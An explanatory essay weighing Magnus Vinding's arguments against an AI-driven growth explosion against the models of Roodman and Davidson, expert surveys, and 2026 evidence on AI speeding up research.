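# Magnus Vinding's case against an AI-driven growth explosion

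## What Vinding claimed and what counts as a growth explosion

The world economy grows by roughly 3 percent a year. Economists measure its size as gross world product (GWP), the inflation-adjusted value of everything produced in a year. Some researchers think growth could speed up enormously this century, mainly because artificial intelligence might take over much of the work of inventing and producing things. The writer Magnus Vinding doubts that such a "growth explosion" will happen, by which he means growth rates orders of magnitude above today's.

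Vinding writes mostly on ethics, in books such as *Suffering-Focused Ethics* and *Reasoned Politics*. He founded the Center for Reducing Suffering with Tobias Baumann. On 7 June 2021 he published a short essay, *Some reasons not to expect a growth explosion*, on his website. He later linked it in the comments under a post on the EA Forum, the discussion site of the effective altruism movement, that defended a growth explosion as plausible. Vinding objected that the post did not engage with the strongest reasons for scepticism, and he offered his essay as an outline of some of them. The post's author answered that economic trends alone would justify a probability of perhaps 5 to 10 percent of a growth explosion this century. With analysis specific to AI, that author's estimate rose above one half.

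Vinding writes that he does "not consider a growth explosion to be the most likely future outcome". He does not call an explosion impossible, and he gives no probability in the essay. In the forum exchange, he described his text as mostly a list of reasons with links to sources, and not much of an argument in itself. The five reasons are that most economists expect no explosion, that innovation and science have slowed down, that Moore's law (the doubling of the transistors on a chip about every two years) is coming to an end, that supercomputers have been improving more slowly for years, and that many technologies are already close to the physical limits of efficiency. He expects the growth rate to keep declining gradually, as he explained in a longer forum post in November 2022.

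### Growth rates, doublings and two thresholds

The differences between these futures are easier to see in doubling times than in percentages. An economy that grows at a yearly rate *g* doubles in ln 2 / ln(1 + *g*) years. At 3 percent growth, it doubles in about 23 years and is about a third larger after a decade, while at 30 percent it doubles in 2.6 years and is nearly fourteen times its original size after a decade. An economy that doubles every two months doubles six times in a year, making it 2⁶ = 64 times as large, which is growth of 6,300 percent. If it doubled every week, the yearly rate would exceed 400 quadrillion percent.

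"Orders of magnitude higher" therefore sets a high threshold, because the plural implies at least two. One order of magnitude above 3 percent is 30 percent, and two is 300 percent, at which the economy quadruples every year. Tom Davidson, who wrote a 2021 report on AI and growth for the foundation Open Philanthropy, uses "explosive growth" for GWP growth above 30 percent a year. Ege Erdil and Tamay Besiroglu, in *Explosive growth from AI automation* (2023), use it for growth an order of magnitude above what is typical of today's frontier economies. Those economies grow at about 2 percent, so this threshold is closer to 20 percent. Vinding gives no number in the essay. In later forum comments, he once referred to the economy doubling in a year or less, which means at least 100 percent growth, and once singled out growth above 1,000 percent as especially unlikely.

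Davidson concluded that explosive growth has a better than 10 percent chance of happening before 2100, while Vinding holds that a growth explosion is not the most likely outcome. These claims are compatible, because Davidson's event is much milder than Vinding's and because an event with a 10 or even 40 percent chance need not be the most likely outcome. Vinding made part of this point in 2022, when he wrote that assigning a 10 percent probability to 30 percent growth is far less radical than assigning the same probability to 6,300 percent growth. His disagreement with the forum author who put the probability above one half is harder to reconcile.

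### What economists project

Vinding's first reason is that economists generally predict that growth rates will keep declining. He cites books by the economists Robert Gordon and Tyler Cowen that explain why growth has stagnated, and two sets of projections.

Stegman and McKibbin (2013), in *Long term Projections of the World Economy*, reviewed ten sources that projected GDP per person 20 to 40 years ahead. Vinding takes from their review that growth will most likely keep falling in most countries. The other set of projections comes from the consulting firm PwC, whose 2015 edition of *The World in 2050* projected that world growth would average just over 3 percent a year from 2014 to 2050, slowing after 2020 as China and other emerging economies matured and working-age populations grew more slowly. On that path, the world economy would double by 2037 and nearly triple by 2050.

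Liu and McKibbin (2025), in *Long-Term Projections of the World Economy*, updated the 2013 review and found that studies still generally agree on slowing growth per person, because of ageing populations, slower technological progress, weaker investment and stagnating education. In June 2026 the World Bank estimated that the world's potential growth, roughly the pace it can sustain, had fallen from 3.6 percent a year in the 2000s to 2.8 percent in the 2010s. It projected about 2.2 percent for this decade if recent trends persist, according to Digital Watch's *World Bank says AI may reshape global growth trajectory* (2026).

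Stegman and McKibbin call their projections baselines and acknowledge that the assumptions are conservative about major technological breakthroughs. This is a serious limitation because they think such breakthroughs are likely within the projection period. Modellers leave them out because nobody knows what form they will take. The review illustrates the difficulty with forecasts of the year 2000 that Herman Kahn and Anthony Wiener made in the 1960s. They foresaw home computers, but missed the mapping of the human genome and expected human hibernation. Liu and McKibbin repeat the caveat in 2025 and add that AI could counteract the slowdown in rich countries.

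The projections show where growth is heading if nothing dramatic happens, and hardly anyone on the other side disputes that. But they are weak evidence about whether something dramatic will happen, because an economist can leave breakthroughs out of a baseline without judging them improbable. They also stop around mid-century, while Davidson asks about growth up to 2100.

### Hanson, Caplan and the weight of expert opinion

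Vinding grants that some economists expect an explosion, but he calls them outliers. He names one, Robin Hanson, whose book *The Age of Em* describes an economy run by emulations of human brains on computers. Hanson thinks such an economy would probably grow explosively, relying on the historical pattern of jumps from one growth regime to a faster one. Fellow economist Bryan Caplan called this "the single craziest claim" in the book and found the arguments for it "astoundingly weak". Vinding quotes both remarks without Caplan's reasons, so they show little more than that a colleague found Hanson's view eccentric. Vinding adds that even Hanson does not expect the explosion within the next couple of decades.

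Vinding writes that economists' opinion is by no means decisive, but he thinks it gives a significant reason to doubt an *imminent* explosion. He also uses it to correct a mistaken impression about who the contrarians are, since the people who expect explosive growth are the ones defying the consensus.

Since 2021, more researchers have joined Hanson in taking the possibility of a growth explosion seriously. Philip Trammell and Anton Korinek reviewed theoretical models in which growth accelerates without limit once AI automates both production and research. Erdil and Besiroglu put the odds of explosive growth by 2100 at about one half if someone develops AI that can broadly replace human labour. By contrast, Daron Acemoglu of MIT calculates that AI will add only around 0.07 percentage points a year to total factor productivity, the part of output that the amounts of labour and capital do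 not explain. Karger, Kuusela and colleagues (2026) set out this range in *Forecasting the Economic Effects of AI* before asking economists what they expect.

### Surveys that ask about AI

Direct questions about AI avoid the main weakness of the baselines, because respondents can't leave AI out of their answers. The simplest example is the Clark Center's 2025 poll *AI and Growth*, which asked panels of prominent US and European economists whether AI would substantially raise the growth of real income per person in the US and Western Europe over the next ten years. Weighted by confidence, 46 percent of the US panel agreed or strongly agreed, 47 percent were uncertain and 8 percent disagreed. The European figures were similar, at 44, 50 and 6 percent.

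That is less optimistic than it looks, because the question did not define "substantially." An economist could agree without expecting growth anywhere near 30 percent. Olivier Blanchard, who agreed, gave better than even odds to an increase in productivity growth of half a percentage point or more.

Between October 2025 and February 2026, Karger and colleagues surveyed 69 economists, 52 AI experts (27 from industry and 25 from policy research), 38 "superforecasters" with a record of unusually accurate predictions, and 401 members of the US public. The questionnaire took eight hours on average. Respondents gave numerical forecasts of US growth, first based on everything they believed about AI and then assuming that AI progress by 2030 would be slow, moderate or rapid. In the rapid scenario, AI surpasses humans at most cognitive and physical tasks, shortens years of research to months or days,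 and runs robots that can help in any home or factory. A capability counted only if AI could deliver it as cheaply and reliably as people do.

The table shows median forecasts of average yearly US GDP growth over the five years before each date. The median 10th and 90th percentile forecasts are in brackets.

| Group | 2030, overall view | 2050, overall view | 2030, if AI progress is rapid | 2050, if AI progress is rapid |
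|---|---|---|---|---|
| Economists | 2.5% | 2.5% | 3.3% | 3.5% (1.0–7.0) |
| AI experts | 2.5% | 3.0% | 3.7% | 5.3% (2.3–9.3) |
| Superforecasters | 2.5% | 2.5% | 3.7% | 4.0% (1.0–7.0) |
| General public | 2.4% | 2.8% | 3.5% | 4.5% (2.5–7.1) |

Economists gave an average chance of 14 percent to the rapid scenario, in which AI outdoes people at most tasks by 2030. If that happened, the typical economist would expect growth of only about 3.5 percent two decades later. This supports Vinding's first reason much better than anything he could cite in 2021, because these economists assumed the breakthrough and still did not forecast explosive growth.

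It does not support his description of economists as predicting a continual decline, though. These economists expect US growth to hold steady or rise slightly from its recent 2.4 percent. Their forecast for the years to 2030 is higher than eight of the nine official and private forecasts that Karger and colleagues used for comparison. Those eight all lie between 1.9 and 2.1 percent.

The survey is also a crude measure of the chance of an extreme outcome. When the researchers pooled the forecasts into one distribution for each group, they capped growth at 10 percent to keep outliers from dominating. The AI experts' 90th percentile in the rapid scenario reached that cap, and some experts forecast growth well above it. Of the 4,866 experts the researchers contacted, only 147 finished the survey, and the final sample includes only two of the famous economists they had hoped for. Reweighting the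 economists' answers by experience and region changed the results little.

According to the Forecasting Research Institute's summary of *Forecasting the Economic Effects of AI* (2026), the economists explained their forecasts by pointing to the decades that electricity and computers took to raise productivity, to ageing populations and trade wars, and to limits on energy, chips and construction. Several doubted that a developed country could sustain double-digit growth, because none has done so before. Much of this overlaps with Vinding's other arguments. If economists are sceptical because of past trends and bottlenecks, their scepticism is not a fully separate reason to doubt a growth explosion.

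A later survey by the same institute found somewhat higher expectations among a different mix of people. Its Longitudinal Expert AI Panel, made up of computer scientists, economists, industry staff and policy researchers, answered questions about growth between 16 June and 7 July 2026. *Experts Forecast Rapid AI Progress Could Bring Health and Wealth Without Happiness* reports the results. If AI progress is rapid, the median expert expects advanced economies to grow by 5 percent in 2050, more than double their recent pace, and emerging and developing economies to stay close to 6 percent. The median expert also gives a one-in-ten chance to growth of at least 10 percent in advanced economies and at least 11 percent in the others, levels that start at about a third of Davidson's threshold.

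Karger and colleagues also found that most of the forecasters' disagreement about the long run came from different beliefs about how highly capable AI would affect the economy, and less of it from different beliefs about how fast AI will advance. This fits Vinding's disagreement with his critics fairly well, because he can concede a great deal about what machines will be able to do and still expect growth to stay slow.

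### Whether higher stakes justify a higher probability

One objection concerns how to act on the forecasts, not their accuracy. If far more is at stake in a world of explosive growth, people who want to improve the future might be wise to act as though such growth were coming, even if it probably is not. Vinding calls this a wager on high-growth scenarios.

Vinding first questions the premise, arguing that a value lock-in, in which one set of values becomes permanently entrenched, could also happen in a slowly growing world. Slow growth may even be the better case to work on, since it leaves more time to gather the knowledge and resources needed to do good reliably. In 2022 he added that near-term growth rates barely affect the size of the long-run future. If civilisation eventually spreads through space at close to the speed of light, 3 percent growth would delay the start of that expansion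 by a few hundred or at most a few thousand years compared with the fastest path physics allows.

Vinding then argues that even if the premise is true, it should not change the probability anyone assigns to an explosion. Someone might give an explosion a 10 percent chance and believe that twenty times as much depends on what people do in that world as in the ordinary one. Multiplying chance by stakes gives the explosive scenario a weight of 2 against 0.9, so that person might reasonably devote more than two-thirds of their effort to it. Their forecast of the world economy should still put the chance of an explosion at 10 percent.

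## How Roodman and Davidson arrive at explosive growth

The case for explosive growth starts from a much longer record than economists use for their projections. *Could Advanced AI Drive Explosive Economic Growth?* (Davidson 2021) cites estimates that the world economy first grew faster than 0.03 percent a year around 5000 BCE, faster than 0.3 percent around 1400 and faster than 3 percent shortly after 1900. The first tenfold increase took more than six thousand years and the second about five hundred, so if the pattern continued, growth would reach 30 percent fairly soon. David Roodman, Davidson's colleague at Open Philanthropy, turned this pattern into a statistical model in 2020. A year later, Davidson asked what had caused the acceleration and whether AI could restart it.

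### Roodman's model

*Modeling the Human Trajectory* (Roodman 2020) uses estimates of GWP from 10,000 BCE to 2019. The series begins at $1.6 billion in 1990 dollars (4 million people times a subsistence income of $400 a year) and ends at $73.6 trillion. The first two estimates are 5,000 years apart. Until about 1800 most people lived barely above subsistence, so for most of the period the series largely reflects estimated population.

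In the technical version, Roodman (2020), *On the probability distribution of long-term changes in the growth rate*, the core of the model is a short equation:

growth rate of Y = s × Y^B

Y is output, s is a constant, and B measures how strongly the growth rate responds to the size of the economy. If B is zero, the economy grows by the same percentage every year. If B is above zero, the percentage rises as the economy gets larger, which is called superexponential growth. Roodman's preferred estimate of B is 0.55, with a standard error of 0.05. At that value, each doubling of the economy multiplies the growth rate by 2^0.55, or about 1.46.

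The arithmetic is simpler with a B of 0.5, which makes the factor 1.41. Suppose the next doubling takes 20 years. The one after that takes about 14 years, the next 10, then 7, then 5, and the whole endless series adds up to a finite time:

20 + 14.1 + 10 + 7.1 + 5 + … = 20 / (1 − 0.707) ≈ 68 years

After 66 years, the economy has doubled ten times and is 1,024 times its original size. The infinitely many remaining doublings all fit into the next two years or so.

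History is bumpier than this, so Roodman added chance. His full equation is

dY = (s Y^(1+B) + δY) dt + σ √(Y × Y^(1+B)) dW

The first bracket contains the accelerating growth and a term, δ, for the gradual loss of what people have built or learned. dW is a random shock at each instant, and σ sets the size of the shocks. A plague or an early invention changes the size of the economy, which changes the speed of all later growth. When Roodman ran twenty simulated histories from 10,000 BCE, growth exploded by 3000 BCE in one and had still not exploded by 5000 CE in others.

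Roodman had hoped that randomness would make infinite output possible but not inevitable, but it made almost no difference. Starting from the GWP of 2019, the model reaches infinity in a median year of 2047, with a 95 percent range of 16 years either side. The chance that it never does so is about 1 in 10^69, assuming the equation is right. Large errors in the ancient data have little effect on the date. When Roodman moved the whole series to the bottom or top of its uncertainty range, the median shifted only to 2050 or 2043. Extending the series back to a million years BCE gave 2041 with one reading per decade after 1950, and 2060 with annual readings. Roodman posted the technical paper on a preprint server in May 2026, and the median year is still 2047.

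### Why Roodman does not expect infinite output

Roodman does not forecast an infinite economy, which is impossible. His equation treats innovation as a stream of infinitely small steps that reach the whole world instantly. Real inventions take time to spread, and including that delay makes output enormous but finite. The equation also leaves out natural resources. In a more detailed simulation, Roodman added a stock of resources that economic activity uses up, and output shot upwards and then collapsed. He concludes that the world economy is less stable than two centuries of fairly even growth suggest. It might surge or crash, and he considers AI the most plausible cause of a surge.

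An older extrapolation of this kind has already failed. In 1960 Heinz von Foerster and two colleagues fitted a similar curve to world population and projected that it would become infinite on Friday, 13 November 2026. Roodman thinks they chose the date tongue in cheek. Population growth slowed instead, and by 2020 the annual rate had halved from its 1968 peak of 2.1 percent.

### Where the model misses

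Vinding replies briefly to Roodman's model in his 2021 essay. He thinks it overlooks most of his reasons for scepticism, and he points to one of Roodman's own graphs. For a series of dates from 1600 onwards, Roodman had fitted the model only to earlier data, simulated many paths forward, and calculated the percentile at which actual GWP fell among them. If the model were correct, these percentiles would be spread evenly from low to high. Vinding observes that virtually all of them from 1600 to 1970 are high, while those from 1980 to 2019 are all low and tend to fall further over time. He considers this a strong sign that the model does not describe the path the economy is actually on.

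Roodman had already made much the same point. GWP in 1820 lies at the 95th percentile of the simulated paths, and the values for 1870 and 1913 are also above the 90th. He takes this as strong evidence that nineteenth-century growth broke with the past. He writes of the four low values since 1990 that "recent global growth has been slower and steadier than the model predicts".

The model's poor fit to recent growth most undermines its predicted date. Without the random and depreciation terms, the time left before output becomes infinite is 1 / (B × the current growth rate). For that to be 28 years in 2019, the economy would have had to be growing at about 6.5 percent a year, roughly twice its actual pace. Davidson makes the same criticism and says such models imply current growth of about 7 percent. He built an alternative that keeps the acceleration but starts from the 3.5 percent average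 of the previous two decades. It delays explosive growth by about 40 years, and he trusts it more than Roodman's version.

A later start does not settle whether growth will speed up again. In forum comments under his 2022 post, Vinding suggested that a curve rising to a peak around 1960 and then falling would fit the record considerably better than Roodman's. Davidson instead looks for what drove the acceleration and why it stopped.

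### The ideas feedback loop

Davidson's explanation starts from a point the economist Paul Romer emphasised, that any number of people can use the same idea at once. A country that doubles its workers and factories can therefore double its output using the same ideas. If its technology also becomes twice as productive, output quadruples. So when more output leads to more workers, more capital and better technology, each round of growth makes the next one faster.

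Before the late nineteenth century, new ideas such as better farming methods raised output, which supported a larger population, and more people came up with more ideas. Davidson calls this the ideas feedback loop. In his illustration, a population needs 100 new ideas to double each time. A small population might take 3,000 years to double the first time, then 1,000 years the second time and 300 the third.

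The loop broke in the richer countries around 1880, when families began to have fewer children even as their incomes rose. After this demographic transition, extra output raised incomes but no longer increased the population. Income per person in the leading economies has grown by about 2 percent a year since 1900, with no upward trend. Roodman's equation leaves out this change and assumes that output still produces more people. Davidson therefore expects the equation to overestimate growth in the twentieth century, and he sees the misfit as confirmation that such models work only while the loop is intact.

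AI could restore the feedback loop. In a shorter summary, *Report on Whether AI Could Drive Explosive Economic Growth* (2021), Davidson imagines AI systems that generate ideas as well as people do. They would design better chips and more efficient software, so that each computer could run more AI systems, and the wealth they created would pay for more computers. The additional systems would then find more ideas. For this to produce explosive growth, AI would have to replace human workers in most jobs, including advanced research, starting businesses and running factories.

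Vinding and Davidson agree that the historical acceleration in growth has stopped. If Davidson is right about why, Roodman's curve is weak evidence about when growth will take off, because that depends on when (and whether) someone builds AI of this kind.

### Accelerating growth when ideas get harder to find

An obvious objection is that research keeps getting harder. Davidson builds the difficulty into his equations. Let A be the level of technology and X the amount of research effort. The technology added each year is

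dA/dt = A^φ × X

Dividing by A gives the percentage growth rate of technology, X / A^(1−φ). If φ is below 1, research effort has to keep rising to hold that rate steady. Davidson uses an estimate of φ = −2.1 for the United States, from the economist Nicholas Bloom and colleagues. The growth rate is then X / A^3.1, so each time technology doubles, research effort must rise by a factor of 2^3.1, or about 8.6, to keep technology growing at the same rate.

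With human researchers, X can grow only as fast as the population and the share of it that does research. Suppose instead that machines do all the work, both in laboratories and in the rest of the economy. Machines are a form of capital, K, so output and research become

Y = A × K and dA/dt = A^φ × K

People reinvest a share s of output in more machines, while a share δ of the existing machines wears out. The stock of machines then grows at the rate sA − δ, which rises whenever technology improves.

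For example, suppose reinvestment adds 8 percent to the stock each year and 5 percent wears out, so the stock grows by 3 percent. After technology has doubled, the same rate of saving adds 16 percent a year and the stock grows by 11 percent. After another doubling, it grows by 27 percent. Each doubling of technology takes far more research than the last, but the number of machines that can do research grows at an increasing rate, so they eventually complete it. Growth accelerates in this way for any value of φ. It stops accelerating only when technology reaches a physical ceiling, and even then it could continue at a high constant rate.

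The result depends heavily on machines doing *all* the work. Davidson discusses a model by Philippe Aghion and colleagues in which AI automates research but people still produce the goods, so output is A × L, where L is the number of workers. With φ below zero, growth in that model slows over time. Davidson replies that fully automated research would probably lead to ways of automating production too. He also cites estimates of φ for computer hardware (0.8) and machine-learning software (0.85), which determine how much output it takes to make more AI systems. Ideas are getting harder to find in these two fields too, but much more slowly than in the economy as a whole.

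A rival explanation for why growth stopped accelerating is that research became too hard, and that family size had little to do with it. Davidson checked this against several growth models. In those models, growth would have kept accelerating through the twentieth century if extra output had still produced extra people, even with research as hard as Bloom and colleagues found it. The demographic transition would also have ended the acceleration even if research had been much easier. This favours Davidson's explanation, the demographic transition, but only for someone who already trusts such models, and he accepts that it is reasonable to remain uncertain.

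### Garfinkel's doubts about the early data

Davidson's account also requires growth to have sped up over thousands of years as the loop strengthened. Ben Garfinkel, a researcher who reviewed a draft of Davidson's report, doubts that it did. As Davidson describes Garfinkel's view, the growth rate may have risen in a single slow step between 1500 and 1900, and new ideas were not the main driver of growth before the industrial revolution. Davidson's own check of the data suggested that growth began accelerating earlier, but he notes that Garfinkel did a longer analysis and concluded otherwise. Davidson grants that true growth rates may have been roughly constant from 5000 BCE to 1600.

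This uncertainty hardly affects the predicted dates. Growth was certainly much slower in the distant past than it is now, and that alone makes a model like Roodman's accelerate. When Davidson refitted the model to shorter series, the probability of explosive growth by 2100 was still above one half as long as the data began in 1300 or earlier. But the stability of the dates is no evidence for the feedback loop, since the model would produce similar dates if Garfinkel were right.

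Better evidence for the loop comes from a 1993 paper by the economist Michael Kremer. He compared five regions that had lost contact with one another by about 10,000 BCE: Eurasia, the Americas, Australia, Tasmania and Flinders Island. By 1500, the regions ranked in the same order by technology as by initial population, as the loop would imply. Chance alone would produce this match one time in 120. However, Eurasia also seems to have had better plants and animals to domesticate than Australia, which could explain part of the ranking.

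Davidson thinks the loop probably played an important part, alongside structural changes around the industrial revolution. He adds that Garfinkel's account would not rule out explosive growth either, because someone who believes in a single step up in growth still has to explain why another could not follow.

### Davidson's probabilities and Vinding's response

Davidson puts the chance of explosive growth by 2100 at more than 10 percent. He multiplies a chance of more than 30 percent that sufficiently advanced AI arrives in time by a chance of more than one third that such AI produces 30 percent growth. The second figure allows for bottlenecks and other obstacles. Both figures are lower bounds, and an appendix to the report gives his actual estimate for explosive growth as about 30 percent.

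The first factor, the probability of human-level AI by 2100, was very uncertain in 2021. Davidson's colleague Ajeya Cotra put it at 80 percent, while his own earlier study of historical analogies had given about 20 percent. Someone who now considers such AI nearly certain this century but accepts the rest of Davidson's argument would put the probability of explosive growth above one third.

Davidson also gives at least a 25 percent chance to a marked slowdown, in which by 2100 the world economy grows only about 1.4 percent a year, doubling every 50 years or so. Both forecasts come from the same theory. He thinks it about 75 percent likely that a growing population, which supplied more researchers, ultimately explains the steady growth of the past century. The United Nations expects population growth to slow sharply, so without AI to replace the missing researchers, technology should advance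 more slowly too.

These are his figures from 2021. Open Philanthropy, now called Coefficient Giving, still publishes the report with the same numbers, under a notice that some of the content may be outdated.

Vinding's essay appeared ten days before Davidson's summary, so its objections to growth models apply only to Roodman. He turned to Davidson the following year in *Two contrasting models of intelligence and future growth* (Vinding, 2022). There he quotes another estimate, in which Davidson puts the probability of the slowdown at around 40 percent, and remarks that Davidson seems to consider it more likely than explosive growth. Vinding finds this "broadly consistent" with his own arguments.

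Vinding and Davidson agree much more closely on the odds of explosive growth this century than on what would happen if machines surpassed every human cognitive ability. Vinding favours the view that human thinking is only one of many limits on growth, and that technology would keep advancing roughly along existing trends even then. Davidson gives such machines a better than one-in-three chance of bringing about explosive growth.

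## Whether the slowdown since the 1960s counts against an explosion

World growth stopped accelerating in the twentieth century and has fallen since the 1960s. Vinding told a critic in 2021 that this fall is perhaps the main reason from long-run trends to doubt an explosion. How much it counts against one depends on what caused it, because only some causes would still matter once machines did the work.

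### Three doublings and slower growth

Vinding measures history in doublings of the economy instead of years. In the 1960s the world economy grew by more than 5 percent a year. It then doubled roughly three times, but by the 2010s it was growing by only about 3 percent a year. Vinding says that in all earlier history, rare fluctuations aside, three doublings brought clearly faster growth. For example, the economy doubled about three times between 600 BC and 1715, and the Industrial Revolution followed. He tentatively concludes that humanity may already have passed its highest growth rates.

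Vinding means a peak in the percentage growth rate. An economy eight times as large that grows at half that rate still adds four times as much output each year.

Vinding thinks the slowdown is better measured in doublings of the economy than in years, which make it look brief because sixty years is a tiny part of economic history. This makes sense for models like Roodman's, because they tie the growth rate to the size of the economy. With Roodman's preferred value of B, 0.55, three doublings should multiply the growth rate by 2^1.65, or about 3.1. A world economy that grew by 5 percent a year in the 1960s should therefore have been growing by nearly 16 percent a year in the 2010s.

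The figures behind the argument hold up fairly well. Vinding uses estimates that the economist Bradford DeLong published in 1998 for the years before 1960, and World Bank data after that. The change of source does not explain the decline, since the World Bank data cover both the 1960s and the 2010s. DeLong's figures give average growth above 5.5 percent from 1950 to 1970. They also put world output in 1955 at $5.43 trillion in 1990 dollars, which after four doublings would be just under $87 trillion. Vinding takes that to be about the size of today's economy. Roodman's series reaches $73.6 trillion in 2019, about 3.8 doublings from DeLong's 1955 figure.

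For the most recent growth rate, Vinding uses 2.65 percent, the World Bank average for 2015 to 2022. The average for 2020 to 2022 alone is 2.01 percent, but he thinks the pandemic makes that figure too low. The World Bank's 2026 projection of about 2.2 percent potential growth for this decade suggests the decline is continuing.

The word "unprecedented" deserves more caution. Roodman's series contains only about fifteen doublings since 10,000 BCE, or five stretches of three. The slowdown is the fifth stretch, so only four earlier cases support the pattern it breaks, and the oldest of these depend on very rough data. If growth was roughly constant from 5000 BCE to 1600, as Garfinkel's work suggests it may have been, then most of Vinding's example from 600 BCE to 1715 shows no acceleration. A sustained fall in growth would still be unusual, but it would no longer interrupt ten thousand years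 of steadily rising growth.

Vinding calls the slowdown weak inductive evidence against an explosion. He uses it mainly against people such as Hanson, who infer from past jumps in growth that another, faster era is coming. He adds that growth has to peak eventually, since even today's rates could continue for a couple of thousand years at most. That makes a peak in the 1960s less surprising, but it gives no reason to think the peak came then rather than later.

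### How much of the fall is due to population

Growth in total output is roughly population growth plus growth in output per person. World population grew by about 2 percent a year in the 1960s, close to its all-time peak, and by about 1.2 percent in the 2010s. In round numbers, the slowdown divides as follows.

| Average yearly growth | 1960s | 2010s | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| World output | 5% | 3% | −2 points |
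| Population | 2% | 1.2% | −0.8 points |
| Output per person | 3% | 1.8% | −1.2 points |

Slower population growth directly accounts for about two-fifths of the fall in economic growth, or about a third if economic growth in the 1960s was closer to 5.5 percent. So Vinding is right that the demographic transition cannot explain the whole slowdown, at least not through the direct effect of adding fewer people.

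The remaining slowdown, in output per person, is harder to interpret because a world average mixes countries that develop new technology with countries that adopt it. In the 1960s, Japan and much of Western Europe grew very fast by catching up with the United States, which they could do only once. In the leading economies, growth per person has been constant for 150 years, according to Open Philanthropy's summary of Davidson's report. A commenter on Vinding's 2022 post objected that it has been falling in rich countries. Both can be true, because a few decades of slower growth barely change a 150-year trend.

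If growth slowed because people had fewer children, AI could reverse the slowdown, since a company can build more computers whatever the birth rate. But if growth slowed because the best discoveries have already been made, AI would face the same shortage of good discoveries.

### Whether ideas are running out

Vinding cites *Are Ideas Getting Harder to Find?*, by Nicholas Bloom and colleagues, for his claim that innovation has slowed down. Davidson takes his value of φ from the same paper. At that value, research effort must grow about 3.1 times as fast as technology to keep progress steady.

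Suppose technology improves by 1 percent a year and the amount of research stops growing. If that rate held, technology would double in 70 years. Under Bloom's estimate, it would take about 244 years, and by then technology would be improving by only 0.12 percent a year.

His other source is an essay by Tyler Cowen and Ben Southwood, *Is the rate of scientific progress slowing down?* Vinding reproduces graphs from it that show a large drop in innovations per person. One graph shows a roughly fivefold drop and relies on Isaac Asimov's 1993 history of science and discovery.

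Robert Gordon's explanation in *The Rise and Fall of American Growth* is that many of the great innovations between 1870 and 1970 could happen only once. Vinding's favourite example is communication. Messages once travelled at the speed of a ship or a horse and now travel at close to the speed of light, so nobody can repeat that improvement. He thinks that several such changes together produced the exceptional growth of the mid-twentieth century, and that a similar combination, let alone a greater one, is unlikely.

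### Karnofsky on the burden of proof

In 2021, Vinding criticised the forum author Holden Karnofsky, a co-founder of Open Philanthropy. Karnofsky agreed that growth had slowed across doublings and considered this important. He said he would have written his series of posts very differently if growth had not slowed and each researcher still produced as many insights as before.

He claimed that the trends don't rule out an explosion firmly enough to dismiss separate evidence about AI. But he went from 5 or 10 percent on trends alone to above 50 percent, which is a large increase. A probability of 5 percent is odds of 1 to 19, and 10 percent is 1 to 9, so just to reach even odds, the evidence about AI has to be 9 to 19 times as likely if an explosion is coming as if it isn't. Vinding replied that the trends impose "a fairly high burden of proof", but he did not put a number on it.

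They also disagreed about what follows if ideas are getting harder to find. Vinding suggested that even digital people (minds that run on computers) might not cause an explosion if most of the insights have already been found. Karnofsky answered that the growth models he relied on already account for this difficulty, and that Vinding needed a more specific, quantitative argument.

By Bloom's estimate, if research effort suddenly rose tenfold, technology that had been improving by 1 percent a year would improve by 10 percent. Research effort would then have to grow by about 34 percent a year to sustain that rate. The number of human researchers could not grow that fast, but the number of AI systems might, if people could build and power enough computers. Vinding said that his main disagreement with Karnofsky was probably about what to expect from hardware. Because new ideas are getting harder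 to find, an explosion would need more AI researchers, but this doesn't show that people couldn't build enough of them.

### The exchange about low-hanging fruit

A commenter on Vinding's 2022 post raised a similar objection. The commenter argued that people always take the easiest discoveries first, yet growth sped up for most of history because more and more people were looking. An observer in 0 AD might have wrongly concluded that growth was unlikely to rise much further, because agriculture, cities and trade had raised it in recent millennia and nobody could invent them twice.

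Vinding gave two reasons why the present is different. The innovations of antiquity did not reach ultimate limits, whereas communication has now reached the speed of light, and no unprecedented decline in growth followed them. He also denied that more research still makes up for ideas becoming harder to find. In the United States, total factor productivity growth has weakly declined for several decades, even though the effective number of researchers has risen steeply.

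The first reason is weak, because a limit on one kind of progress is little evidence of limits on kinds nobody has thought of yet. The second is better, and the commenter had already conceded that declining growth is significant evidence for Vinding's view. But the argument about low-hanging fruit then adds little, since it depends on the same slowdown it is supposed to explain. Vinding accepts that these lines of evidence are closely related.

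The commenter also doubted the graph based on Asimov's book. A historian writing in 1993 might not have recognised which recent discoveries would prove important, or might have missed some of them as science split into more fields. Either error would make the latest decades look less inventive than they were. The commenter added that innovations per person seem to drop from about 1900, long before growth fell.

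Vinding accepted the doubts about Asimov. He saw no conflict in the dates, because a growing population could have hidden the drop for a while. He also thought the graphs might understate the problem, because computers have increasingly extended human thinking since about 1950. If innovation per person still fell, innovation per unit of computing or per scientific instrument must have fallen much further.

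The commenter first called falling innovation per person the strongest challenge to the case for an explosion, but later decided that the two were compatible. The commenter admitted they hadn't checked the mathematics. Davidson's model supports the later view, because in it growth can accelerate even though ideas get harder to find.

### What AI added to research by 2026

In 2021 and 2022, both sides had to argue about artificial researchers in the abstract. Some direct evidence now exists, mostly from the companies that build AI. For *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), the nonprofit evaluator METR examined internal data from Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models. METR takes no payment for such work, according to *Anthropic is rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls* (Chan and Huamani, 2026).

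Lorica (2026) reports in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* that the study took 11 weeks and included interviews with about 15 employees. METR estimated that Anthropic was improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as between March 2024 and October 2025. It ruled out faster growth in the computing power used to train the models as the explanation, and tentatively attributed about 80 percent of the current acceleration to help from AI.

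The speed-up is evidence for the feedback loop, but its size is uncertain. Estimates range from 1.1 to 2.9 times depending on how METR analyses the benchmarks, and the figure drops to 1.4 when METR includes models from other companies. Mowshowitz (2026) points out in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* that the acceleration is much harder to see in public models alone. METR found no bottleneck or strong diminishing returns that would prevent further acceleration, but Anthropic redacted the analysis of bottlenecks, along with most of the evidence METR considered most informative.

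The 80 percent figure is also disputed. Tadepalli (2026), in *R&D compute explains much of Anthropic's acceleration*, argues that researchers need computing power to test their ideas as well as to train finished models. If AI helps them produce more ideas, the company has a reason to buy more computing power for experiments. When Tadepalli counts that extra computing power separately, AI's share of the acceleration falls below half. He uses a simple model for illustration:

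software progress ∝ labour^0.55 × research compute^0.45

Labour here includes both people and AI. With a fixed amount of computing power, doubling the rate of progress would take about 3.5 times as much labour. If computing power also doubles, twice the labour is enough. In this model, adding artificial researchers speeds up progress, but by less and less unless computing power grows too.

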